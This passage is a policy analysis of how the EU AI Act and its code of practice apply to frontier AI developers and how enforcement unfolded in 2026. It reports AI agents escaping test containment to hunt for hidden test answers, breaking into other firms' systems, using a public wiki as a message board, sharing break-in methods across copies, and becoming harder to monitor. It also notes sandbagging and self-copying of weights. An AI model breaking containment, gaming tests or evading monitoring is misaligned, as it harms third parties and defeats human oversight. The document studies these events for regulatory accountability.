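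The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is 1% of its current revenue. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must take account of any commitments the company made under the code of practice.

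Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can also see the evidence against it, although some documents may be open only to its outside lawyers and experts. If fined, it can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

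A fine that arrives after several years does little to change how a company handles a model that improves every few months. Interim measures are much faster, and a company may fear losing access to Europe during a launch more than a fine.

### Models that a company uses only internally

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Such internal deployment can be as risky as a public release, particularly if the company lets the model write code or help build its successor with little supervision. California's frontier AI law explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU AI Act has no such explicit requirement, so lawyers have to work out whether it covers internal deployment from provisions written mostly for products.

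In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies and tests frontier models, examines the arguments for and against the Act covering internal deployment. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment, but acknowledges that the question is open.

The Act's rules on AI systems may cover systems that a developer uses only internally. Article 2(1) applies to providers that put a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin seems to fit that definition. The article also covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system in their work, which could include the same engineers. It covers companies outside the EU too if people use their system's output in the EU, so an agent that runs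 only in California might come under the Act if it sends research results to the developer's staff in Paris.

Pistillo also considers whether internal use could itself count as placing on the market. The definition includes "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" and doesn't require a sale. Another EU regulation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

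The main objection is that these routes mostly concern systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models. For GPAI models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Pistillo answers with recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much useful work, nearly every important internal model will be part of a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful model.

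The rest of recital 97 undermines this otherwise persuasive argument. It excludes a provider's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this sentence only in a footnote, though it is the part of the Act that most directly addresses internal use. The European Commission follows the same test in its guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

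The answer then depends on what the model does. An unreleased agent that keeps a public chatbot running is probably covered, as is one that screens job applicants in Europe. An agent that helps design next year's model is a harder case. The company could argue that this is purely internal research, but the Commission could reply that a company whose product is AI models can't provide its service without developing them.

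The Act also has two exemptions for research. One, in Article 2(6), excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo borrows the boundary from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research to improve a product or a production process. On this reading, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour would qualify as science, but a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

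The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, so a project's scale is a poor guide to whether it is pure science. Purpose is not much clearer, since a general discovery about learning may end up in the next commercial model. Still, a company that plans to sell a model would struggle to claim that it built the model solely for science.

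Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when internal deployment begins, because that puts a system into service. The argument applies only to systems used in the EU, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" refers to a provider's own use in the EU.

None of these arguments clearly applies to a model that only American staff use, on American servers, for work that never leaves the United States. Pistillo's arguments all require some connection with Europe, such as an employee, an output or a market. Most large developers have European offices and so may create that connection unintentionally, but they could remove it by keeping their European staff away from the model.

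### Models still in training or testing

It is unclear when the Act's duties begin for a model that a company is still developing but plans to sell in Europe. Article 2(8) seems to exempt the company until launch, but the notification duty can begin before training does, and Article 55 covers risks that come from development.

The European Commission interprets the Act as imposing duties early in a model's development. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run, and the provider should assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Signatories to the code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

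The Act's duties during training would be difficult to enforce before launch, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a company with an unreleased model hasn't done that yet. These duties probably work best in retrospect. Once the company launches the model, the Commission can ask what it did about the risks during training and penalize it if the answer is inadequate. But if the company abandons the model after an accident, it may never become that model's provider.

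The duties already apply, however, if a company is testing an improved version of a model that it sells in Europe, because the guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. An accident in such a test could be a reportable incident. If the company trained the test model from scratch, it has a much better argument that the duties don't apply. After an accident such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, lawyers would therefore first need to know which models were involved and what they were built from.

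### What the Act cannot do

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission of a large model, but the developer does not need permission to train or release it. The Commission also cannot stop a training run abroad. Its strongest measures, including recall and interim bans, concern availability in the EU, so an American company could comply fully and keep selling the model everywhere else.

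Recall is also less useful for open-weight models, because the Commission can make a developer take down the official download but can't retrieve the copies people have already made.

A company that never offers its model in Europe, and keeps others from doing so, has almost no obligations under these rules. A company that breaks the Act and then leaves the EU market is still liable for the earlier breach, but the Commission would need assets from which to collect a fine. Member states can help the Commission seize assets or bank balances within the EU. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so a company with no European assets could probably ignore a fine for as long as it stayed out of Europe.

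## What the code of practice asks, who signed it and what it changed

The code of practice supplies much of the detail that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves out. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as one way for companies to show they meet the Act's duties.

### How the code came about

The EU normally adds detail to its product laws through technical standards, which can take years to write. The duties for general-purpose models were to begin in August 2025, so the AI Office organised the writing of a code of practice, which could be finished sooner. Prović describes an eleven-month process in which thirteen independent experts wrote the text and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on four successive versions. The experts in charge of the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje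 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

Nearly everyone with an interest in the text lobbied over it. Chatham House reported that some civil society groups accused the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. The heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in both the Act and the code, but the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

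The text became shorter and less prescriptive between drafts. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had no key performance indicators, which officials could have used to judge whether a company was doing what it promised. It contained sixteen commitments for the most capable models, and the final version has ten. The reduction is partly editorial, since outside evaluation, security and incident reporting all remained.

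The provisions in earlier drafts to protect whistleblowers were weakened more. According to Prović, the final text only refers to an existing EU directive that probably doesn't cover employees in the United States, though the text also lists not retaliating against staff as one example of a healthy "risk culture", which is much weaker than a commitment. Nobody outside the process can say which of these changes resulted from the companies' lobbying, since the experts had their own reasons to simplify.

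### The three chapters

The code has 40 measures, by the count of EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Three make up the transparency chapter, which comes with a standard form for recording how a provider built a model and what the model can do. Five concern copyright, including a promise to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting training data. A company that keeps to the five copyright measures has shown that it meets the AI Act's copyright duty, but a court could still find that it infringed copyright.

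The other 32 measures make up the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover between five and fifteen companies at any time. Prović noted that about 33 models were already above the Act's compute threshold when the code came out.

### One model's path through the safety chapter

Suppose a Californian developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that it is training a model above the threshold. It plans to launch the model in Europe on 1 September. The duties and deadlines it would face come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

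By 29 March, four weeks after the notification, the company's management must approve a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how the company assesses and reduces risk. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company must, among other things, estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

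The company also has to divide up responsibility for risk. The safest way to comply is to have a senior executive who does not run research or products monitor risk. This part of the code is hard enough to apply that the European Commission published a legal study of it fifteen months later. The study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), contains a detailed checklist for companies and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

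**Identifying the risks.** While the model is in training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance each time the computing used doubles. Before launch it must carry out a full assessment, which always covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

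The company must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or democratic processes, but it decides which of them count as systemic. It must always test for bioweapons risks, for example, but can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. This discretion partly supports the complaint by some critics that the drafts weakened protections for fundamental rights.

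**Testing.** The company's testers must try as hard to get dangerous behaviour out of the model as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can because it has detected a test. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, and the code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most evaluations. If the company first spends another 20 business days advertising for evaluators, it has to start by about 7 July.

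A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter because qualified evaluators are scarce (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** For each of the four risks, the company must have set measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin. Suppose the company's top tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. The new model completes 42%, but the testers think better tools could add ten percentage points. That margin brings the result to 52%, so the company treats the model as having reached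 the tier. It must add the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier and repeat the assessment. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

This is the most important promise in the code, but the company chooses the 50%, the ten points and the set of break-ins. The code only requires the company to justify those choices to the AI Office.

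**Security.** The company must protect the model's weights against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and against capable criminals. The code defines these criminals as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum list does not include hackers working for a foreign state, but the company must also prepare for any other attackers it expects. The prescribed measures include encryption, a register of every copy of the weights, and sealed environments for running models. Protection of this last kind failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

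A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the exempt model. But by one measure, open-weight models were recently only about three months behind the best proprietary ones, so the commitment could stop applying to a leading model within months of its launch.

By 1 September the company must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report at launch and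 the full one by 22 September.

So officials may see the full safety case three weeks after the public can use the model, and they cannot delay the launch by taking longer to review it. The company may also redact whatever its home state's national security laws require, which would give the US government a lawful way to keep details of a model's hacking abilities from EU officials.

**After launch.** The company must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace it. It must also report serious incidents, counting from the day it learns that its model was involved:

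| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If the company discovers on 10 October that the model has broken into another firm's servers, the first report is due by 15 October. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

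The public sees little of this, because a company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information. Outsiders have to use documents written for a different audience to infer whether the code works.

### What a company gains by signing

Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the code's preamble, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes a bit too far when it describes the main benefit as a presumption of compliance. A simpler relationship with the regulator is a more certain benefit. The European Commission concentrates on whether a signatory keeps to the code, and it promised to treat early signatories that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see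 EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

Signatories also have a say in how officials apply the code. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a task force under the AI Office, and the task force first met in January 2026 to coordinate guidance and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*).

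A company that doesn't sign the code has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the law. The European Commission suggests doing so with a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code. This makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A company can argue that its own method is as good, but will probably have to do so measure by measure.

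Signing the code takes away little of a developer's freedom, because a signatory can withdraw at any time. A developer that withdrew would still have to obey the Act, and the AI Office would want to know why.

### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on the first list, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025. The list later grew to 28, but by September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 full signatories. Eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, had disappeared from the list with no explanation there, and one had joined. None of the eight is a frontier developer, so their departure hardly matters for safety.

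Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, the large American signatories, all remained on the list, which also includes Mistral and Cohere. The list includes no Chinese developers, although several Chinese companies make open-weight models that Europeans can download.

Some signatories were more enthusiastic than others. Anthropic argued that the industry needs rules requiring companies to document how they handle risk, and pointed out that the code's frameworks build on Anthropic's own policy. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

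xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, signed only the safety chapter. In its statement, which The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes, the company supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and must show in some other way that it does.

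Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier AI development in Europe.

The complaint about scope has some basis, because Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but doesn't mention outside evaluators, free access for researchers or a separate executive for risk. The code's defenders can argue that a voluntary document may go further than the law, since a company that dislikes the extras can decline them, as Meta did. But the AI Office also proposes the code as the benchmark for companies that decline, which weakens that argument.

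### Had the companies been doing it already?

The best evidence on this comes from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports published with new models, for passages that matched each safety measure in the third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

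This supports the view that the EU wrote down what the industry was already doing. Prović takes a similar view of the code, except for its copyright chapter, and argues that it was designed more to formalise norms that companies and governments had already accepted, for instance at a 2024 summit in Seoul, than to export new rules. The code also defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most capable models accept as best.

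But the mapping doesn't fully support this reading. A relevant passage in a document may be a vague statement of intent, and Stelling and colleagues stress that they did not assess whether anyone complied. Five companies out of more than a dozen are also a minority, and they need not be the same five for each measure, so the mapping doesn't show that every company already follows all the measures. The comparison also used the third draft, so it can't show how much of the final text was new.

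The timing is also a problem, because many of the documents date from after the EU had agreed on the Act, and some from after the first drafts of the code. A company that expected to face a rule may have adopted the practice early, in which case the EU helped to create the precedent. It is equally possible that companies wrote their frameworks for their own reasons and then persuaded the experts to copy them.

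On the other reading, most of the content was familiar but its legal status changed. A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. It can also easily revise one. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary, between September 2023 and February 2026. A signatory to the code can change its framework too, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within days. At least once a year, it must also check whether it has followed its own framework and note any lapses.

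This second reading is more convincing about procedure than about substance. A signatory can't easily stop having a framework, testing for the four risks or reporting incidents, but it can raise the threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous if it can justify the new one. The code limits this a little by requiring methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so if one developer finds a better way to test for sandbagging, the others can't rely on their old method forever.

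AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the more optimistic case that outside evaluation and incident reports address an old concern about companies judging the safety of their own models. These are also the measures for which it is likely to matter most whether compliance is voluntary or legally required. A company has obvious reasons to test its model before launch, but fewer reasons to report an accident to a foreign regulator within five days.

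### What changed in the companies' documents

In its first few months, the code had no clear effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, the two developers with the most established frameworks for managing risk. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison made in November by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gives the date of each developer's framework then in force. Anthropic's was from May and OpenAI's from April, so both were older than the final code, which dates from July. Google DeepMind had issued a new version in September and xAI in August, three weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter. Meta had revised its framework on 14 July, four days before refusing to sign, so having a framework evidently did not depend on signing.

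A clearer effect came on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the EU code and California's frontier AI law. Anthropic also now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it lists alongside its voluntary policy. Legal requirements are the obvious reason for these documents, though California's law may have contributed as much as the EU's.

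The list of risks helps to separate the code's influence from that of California's law. OpenAI's new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. Those are the same four risks that the code lists. California's law has no category for manipulation, and in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its main safety policy tracks. OpenAI probably would not have included manipulation in the new framework thirteen months later without the code. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the code came out, but it had already been researching the subject and might have added it anyway.

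This is probably the best public example of the code changing a developer's safety documents, though a modest one. A new heading in a framework doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models differently or would hold one back because it was too persuasive. OpenAI also says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

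Having two separate documents could have a drawback. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise regulators only what it must and to keep its more ambitious goals in a policy it can revise freely. It is not clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but an outsider should check both documents before concluding that a company has raised its standards.

The system cards that companies publish with new models are even weaker evidence of the code's effect. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* points out that the company had already published them with major releases for years. The code also requires model reports, but these go to the AI Office, and companies need not publish the most novel contents, such as plans for the next six months and random samples from tests. The code may therefore have given officials far more new information than it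 gave the public.

### Does it apply outside Europe?

The tests and safeguards mostly apply outside the EU too, because a developer assesses a model once and its framework covers the model wherever people use it. Training and security are hard to divide by region for the same reason. According to Tech Jack Solutions, OpenAI has divided legal responsibility between an Irish company, which oversees the EU duties, and an American one, which oversees the Californian duties. This determines which company answers to which regulator, but doesn't require two sets of tests.

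The paperwork is easier to confine to Europe, because a developer can send incident reports and unredacted model reports only to the AI Office. Christoph argues that companies would use one set of documents worldwide if the AI Office gave the reports a standard structure that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could also use. If every company uses its own format, other countries will design their own forms, and a developer might have to prepare five different packages. In that case the code's reporting duties would spread much less than its testing duties.

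The Commission has also used the code to raise questions about models that Europeans can't buy. In April 2026 it was in talks with Anthropic about the company's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Its spokesman argued that Anthropic's commitment to the code includes assessing and reducing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). It is doubtful that the Act covers such models, so Anthropic's signature gave officials a better basis for the talks, but no way to make the company change anything.

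### What refusing has cost

Meta and xAI can sell their models in the EU without signing the whole code, because the law requires them to comply with the Act, not the code. Refusing mostly means extra work and less lenience from the regulator. Meta has to justify its measures under all three chapters, and xAI under the two it didn't sign. Meta can't expect the lenience that the AI Office offered new signatories, and xAI can expect it only for the safety chapter.

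Even this disadvantage may be smaller than it looked in 2025. When the AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, it expected providers either to have signed or to have complied with the three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission questioned signatories too. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Meta can easily afford the legal work of a longer correspondence with Brussels. Refusing to sign would become expensive if the AI Office found that Meta's own measures fell short of the Act, because Meta could not then cite the code in its defence or ask for a smaller fine for having followed it.

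## What EU enforcement has done since August 2026

Between 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers took effect, and 6 December, the Commission learned of possible problems and obtained documents about them. It did not open a formal investigation, test a model, demand changes or impose a fine, all of which it can do if the documents raise enough concern.

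| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies report incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents, but OpenAI did not formally report at least one other |
| Formal requests for information | First batch in August, then requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October |
| Formal investigation | None opened, though the Commission was preparing two |
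| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None announced |
| Order to change, restrict or recall a model | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility in September |
| Fine | None |

### A small office with new powers

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The whole office is larger because it also promotes the use of AI and works with national authorities. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably mostly the same people as the 36, because the New York Times found only about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

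About 33 models were already above the compute threshold in 2025, so the unit has roughly one person per model. If it divided its staff evenly among the code of practice's four main risks, nine people would have to cover bioweapons and similar threats across all developers that sell in Europe. In May, five members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

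In June the Commission appointed the Act's panel of independent scientists, who advise the AI Office on enforcement. The office also has a lead scientific adviser for testing models, a complaint tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential contact tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool could be the most valuable of these because employees often know of problems their company hasn't reported, but EU law probably doesn't protect whistleblowers in the United States.

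### The July incidents and who knew about them

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing two models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had left the test environment to look for the hidden answers to the test. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

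Accounts of how the EU learned of the incidents seem to conflict. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

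Both can be right, because companies report incidents to the AI Office, which does not have to tell members of parliament about them. In OpenAI's case, "before" presumably means before its own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. The official gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the code of practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

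The reporting duty gave officials a private account from each company, but Benifei's complaint is, in effect, that nobody else in Europe benefited. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack without knowing who was behind it, and other companies that might have been exposed knew even less.

### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of "the most advanced" models. She said not all providers received requests because the Commission had already been in close contact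 with some of them.

The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may not have been among the first to receive formal requests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later said that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet talking informally to the AI Office, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). If so, the two developers whose models had broken into other companies' systems received a formal demand later than competitors with no known incident of that kind. This follows from the Commission's preference for informal talks, which gives companies a reason to cooperate early. The drawback is that companies risk much less by giving a misleading answer in an informal conversation than in reply to a formal request.

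In its safety questions, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, both online and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

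The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one can expect a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

In a separate set of requests, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The duty to publish a summary had begun a year earlier. Euractiv had already found that many developers published only sketchy summaries and some published none. This duty is among the easiest in the Act to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, so compliance may well be worse with duties that only the company can observe.

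### Unreported incidents and the recall warning

Incidents that OpenAI had not announced drew attention in September. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

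A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident. The office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Euractiv states that it did not, but KIberblick, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Regnier would not say when that report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it.

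The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, because the incident it clearly reported was the worst one known. A narrow reading is easy to defend for the wiki incident, where the agents seem to have done little damage, but harder for the RubyGems incident if the researchers are right. OpenAI could still argue that an attempt to exploit a flaw is not yet a breach.

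On the day the researchers published their evidence, a journalist asked Regnier what the Commission could do. He replied that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to KIberblick, the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

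The warning changed nothing legally, and the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue with the company before ordering a recall. A recall would also be a poor remedy, because the models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Taking a model away from European customers would not make a test environment in California more secure, so a recall would only put pressure on the company. KIberblick considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

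### Formal questions, and a dispute about the law

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents over the summer. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests came in October, about ten weeks after an official said on 31 July that a more formal follow-up was possible. By then, OpenAI had already moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

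Virkkunen insisted on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several lawyers disagreed, because both companies' incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts testing before release. Küsters concluded for this reason in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch took the opposite view of this case in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), but warned that companies might not have to report future incidents.

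Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which model was being tested. Digital SME, an alliance of small European technology firms, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol is already available in Europe, so OpenAI has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. This seems the better argument, at least for Sol. The exemption might still cover the second model if OpenAI built it separately. The same distinction applies to Anthropic's Claude models.

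OpenAI's decision to report the break-in is slight evidence that it thought the duty applied, though a careful company might have reported it anyway. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have also suggested that the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The question would then be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in, rather than whether it reported it.

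The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what they did in July, because both incidents happened before it gained the power to punish breaches.

None of this prevents the Commission from asking questions. The dispute would matter far more if it imposed a fine and the company appealed.

### The November follow-up and the position in December

In November the Commission disclosed more of what it was asking the companies. They had to describe every time a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. The scientific panel had contributed questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk cites a report that described these as requests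 for additional information. It isn't clear whether the AI Office sent a second round of questions in November or whether details of the October requests only became public then.

The most useful question covers every breach of containment, whether or not the company considers it serious, so it closes the gap that RubyGems exposed. If OpenAI left out a case and officials later learned of it, the omission could itself lead to a fine.

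The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Küsters doubts that this offers much practical protection. A person who examines one record may spot a problem, but a company running millions of tasks needs a system that alerts it to problems in time. Technical details of the Hugging Face attack, presented at a security conference in August, showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break in, which makes watching any single copy less informative.

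On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under the Act, no order and no fine. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from both companies, but this was separate from the AI Office's enforcement powers.

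### Are questions enough?

In November three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement. Two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They argue that the EU should be able to check these claims independently, including how much computing power a company used and how a model performed in tests.

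A regulator that relies on companies to identify their own serious incidents will miss those that a company overlooks or considers harmless. The RubyGems case supports this concern. OpenAI's agents were active there in May, but the public learned of it in September, from outside researchers. Formal requests for information help only partly. Companies risk a fine for a false answer, but officials need another source of information to discover that it is false.

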